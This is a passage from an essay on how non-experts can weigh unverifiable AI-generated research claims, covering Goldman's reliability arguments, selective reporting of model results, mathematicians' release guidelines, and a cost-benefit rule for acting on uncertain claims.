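If X endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, its endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by a factor of 4. A claim that began with a 10% chance of being true then has a 31% chance. If Y is equally reliable and judges independently, its endorsement multiplies the odds by 4 again, and the chance rises to 64%. But if Y copies X, it endorses everything X does, so the second factor is 1 and the chance stays at 31% however many copyists are added. Goldman's example is a guru with devoted followers. Correlated errors among AI models that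 share training data also bring the second factor closer to 1, though not all the way. The same would apply to human reviewers who had learned a subject from the model they were reviewing.

Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI companies also gain from impressive results. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a joint statement by mathematicians from a workshop in the Netherlands, criticises companies for publicising results to suit the market, before other mathematicians have had time to evaluate them. A commercial interest is a reason to give the company's own assurances less weight, though it doesn't make a theorem false.

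### Where a machine's track record stops helping

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice who can't judge an expert's present claims can still judge some of the old ones, because some claims become easy to check later. Few people today can calculate whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy have good reason to trust the next one.

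A track record is stronger evidence when a lucky guess is unlikely. Goldman mentions the engineers who had to find a series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the Moon among practically endless options. The prediction of Na3Cl was impressive for a similar reason, because USPEX had to pick one structure from an enormous number of possibilities before anyone made the compound.

A machine can quickly build up a long track record, but Goldman's argument supports trust only within the domain where the expert has succeeded. A model's record of proving hundreds of theorems gives a biologist little reason to trust its proposed explanation of a disease. A human expert's degrees and job titles roughly indicate where their domain ends. A model has no such credentials, so a novice would need some expertise to decide which of its past successes are relevant.

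Testing a system in many fields would help estimate how accurate it is in a field where nobody can judge its claims. Suppose two systems have each been right about 60% of the time across ten fields. The first scored between 55% and 65% in every field, while the second scored 95% in five fields and 25% in the other five. The first would probably score about 60% in an eleventh field. The second might do very well or very badly, so its average is almost useless as a forecast. Even the first system's record comes only from fields where someone could mark the answers, so it may not hold where nobody can.

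A developer can also choose which results to show. If a program makes 1,000 guesses, each with a 1% chance of being right, it will be right about ten times. A reader who sees only those ten will think much better of the program than one who sees all 1,000.

### The advisory group's rules for AI mathematics

On 21 September 2026, about two weeks before it published its 722 manuscripts, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems in mathematics. Other mathematicians could not use the model or read most of the proofs, so they could not yet judge most of the results.

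OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about joining an external advisory board. According to the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), the mathematicians decided to form AGMAI as an independent group instead. Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, accept no payment for the work and have no power over any company's decisions.

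AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens with a request that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. Mathematicians normally expect a paper's authors to understand its argument, to have checked it themselves and to answer questions about it in seminars. The person who prompts an AI system may be unable to do any of this.

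The rest of the group's advice is for companies that carry on. Business Standard reports that the group urged them to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing power they used, and not to use the results as marketing. OpenAI followed part of this advice in October, when it released summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power, and the number of problems attempted along with the manuscripts. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

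### Why the number of attempts matters

A model's failed attempts are some of the best evidence available about results that nobody can check one by one. If reviewers could check every result, the number of failures would hardly matter. For example, a theorem whose formal proof matches its statement is true whether the model solved one problem in two or one in a thousand.

Suppose two companies each publish 100 results. Each has an internal check that passes every correct result and 5% of the wrong ones.

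| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 200 | 1,050 |
| Correct results | 95 | 50 |
| Wrong results | 105 | 1,000 |
| Wrong results that pass the check | 5 | 50 |
| Results published | 100 | 100 |
| Share of published results that are wrong | 5% | 50% |

The two lists could look equally convincing to a reader without the domain knowledge to judge them. But if that reader knew the number of attempts, they could tell that B's list deserves much less trust, even with only a rough idea of how good the internal checks were.

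How a company chose its problems matters too. It might have picked questions similar to ones its model had already solved, so its success rate would be a poor guide to harder questions. It might also have left out whole subjects after a few bad attempts. A useful disclosure would include the list of problems, the date the company finalized it, and the result of every attempt. A disclosure of this kind helped readers of Anthropic's report on ART. They know that ten further searches missed the repeats, so they can tell that the first search was lucky.

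Drug companies used to run several trials and publish only the favourable ones. Since 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has told its member journals to publish a trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. Anyone can then look for registered trials that never reported a result. AI companies could similarly register a list of problems before running a model on them, but a model can attempt a problem in minutes, so a company could easily try it privately before registering it.

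### Rules from journals, preprint servers and funders

Most of the other rules about AI-generated research concern responsibility more than selection. According to the summary in the London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), researchers should disclose their use of AI tools, take responsibility for the correctness of their results and cite earlier work properly. The declaration also encourages professional bodies and funders to write policies on AI in publication and review. The Next Web reports that the declaration asks mathematical organisations to set standards for the particular risks of automated methods and to insist on peer-reviewed publication. These recommendations are not binding.

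Preprint servers publish papers without full peer review, so they could be a natural place for claims that nobody can judge yet. But in October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting survey articles that had not already passed peer review, because AI had made papers without new research results so easy to write. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) discusses this rule as one response to a wider problem. Writing a plausible paper used to take so much expertise and time that the effort filtered out many bad ones, but AI has made writing much easier without making checking easier to the same extent. A similar rule for new results would exclude claims that no reviewer is yet competent to judge.

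Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" alongside each paper. This is a graph of the paper's claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, with links showing which ones support or contradict each other. The author lays out the argument once so that later readers don't have to. Suppose a field has 100 qualified people who can each spend 40 hours a year on reviewing. At 20 hours per paper, they can check 200 papers a year, or 400 if blueprints halve the time.

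Blueprints might help most with claims that fall between fields, since a chemist who joined the review years later could go straight to the chemical assumptions. They are still at the prototype stage, and Ma notes that breaking an argument into good parts takes expert judgment. If an AI system produced the argument and nobody understands it, the author may have to let the system draw the graph too, and the graph could then repeat the argument's mistakes.

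Disclosure has other drawbacks. Companies compete on their methods and often delay publishing them. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but more than a year passed before the methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, according to Scientific American. In biology, a full record could also help someone misuse the result.

### When to act on an uncertain claim

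People sometimes have to act before anyone can check a claim, and doing nothing is also a decision. Let p be the chance that the claim is true, B the gain from acting on it if it is true, and L the loss from acting on it if it is false. The average result of acting is

p × B − (1 − p) × L.

If doing nothing counts as zero, it is worth acting when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × L. Dividing both sides by p × L gives

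B / L > (1 − p) / p.

In the earlier example, a claim approved by the weak reviewer had a 12% chance of being true. The right-hand side is then 0.88/0.12, so the gain must be more than about seven times the loss.

Suppose the claim is that an existing drug would help with a fatal disease, and it has a 12% chance of being true. A laboratory test costs $10,000, and a true claim would be worth $200,000 to the laboratory. The laboratory therefore gains $190,000 if the claim is true and loses $10,000 if it is false, so the test is worthwhile on average when the chance of truth is above 5%. Here the average gain is 0.12 × $190,000 − 0.88 × $10,000, or $14,000, although the test will probably find nothing.

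Now suppose a doctor is thinking of giving the drug to patients whose standard treatment adds two years of life. The drug would add five years if the claim is true and none if it is false, and patients can't take both. Switching would therefore gain three years or lose two, so the possible gain is only 1.5 times the possible loss. The doctor should switch only if the claim has more than a 40% chance of being true. If the chance is about 12%, patients who switch would lose about 1.4 years on average.

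For patients with no other treatment, the only loss might be the drug's side effects. If these are as bad as losing three months of life, the ratio is 20 and trying the drug passes the test, preferably in a trial where doctors can learn from the results. The same claim can therefore justify an experiment or a last-resort treatment while being far too uncertain for routine use.

A positive laboratory test would change the answer. If the test comes out positive for 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16 and raises the chance that the claim is true from 12% to 69%. If the test also reliably predicts how patients respond, this is enough to justify replacing the standard treatment.

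Before Alpöge's proof, mathematicians published many theorems that explicitly assumed the Riemann hypothesis. Readers knew which results would fail if the hypothesis did, which limited the damage from a mistake. Scientists could likewise label results that depend on an unjudged machine claim. Without such labels, a false claim can spread unnoticed, as the wrong structure of LuNiSn4 did through the Materials Project.

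### Choosing p, and the cost of waiting

The rule needs a value for p, which is hard to estimate for a claim that nobody can judge. If p could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, the gain needed to justify acting could be anywhere from 99 times the loss down to 2.3 times. An action whose gain is 150 times its loss is worthwhile throughout this range, while one whose gain is only 1.5 times its loss is never worthwhile. For ratios between 2.3 and 99, the decision depends on the unknown value of p. The gain and the loss may also fall on different people. An AI company that profits from a medical claim might accept a risk that patients would refuse.

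The losses from shelving a claim are hard to see, so shelving looks safer than it is. If a laboratory shelves 1,000 claims and each has a 12% chance of being true, it has shelved about 120 true ones. The rule counts this loss, since B is what the laboratory gives up by not acting. In practice, though, people can name the patients a false claim harmed but not those a neglected true claim would have helped, so they are likely to be too cautious.

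Testing all 1,000 claims at $10,000 each would cost $10 million, which few laboratories could afford. But a laboratory could test 50 chosen at random. If six were true, the best estimate of p for the whole group would be 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 24%. Under the decision rule, the gain needed to justify acting on an untested claim from the group would then be between about 3 and 19 times the loss. Some of the tests may also uncover a discovery.

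A laboratory can't sample claims about new phenomena in this way, because scientists don't agree on what would count as a positive result. It may still lose little by acting on such a claim if it only builds a second detector that works on a different principle, which most of Weber's critics did not do.
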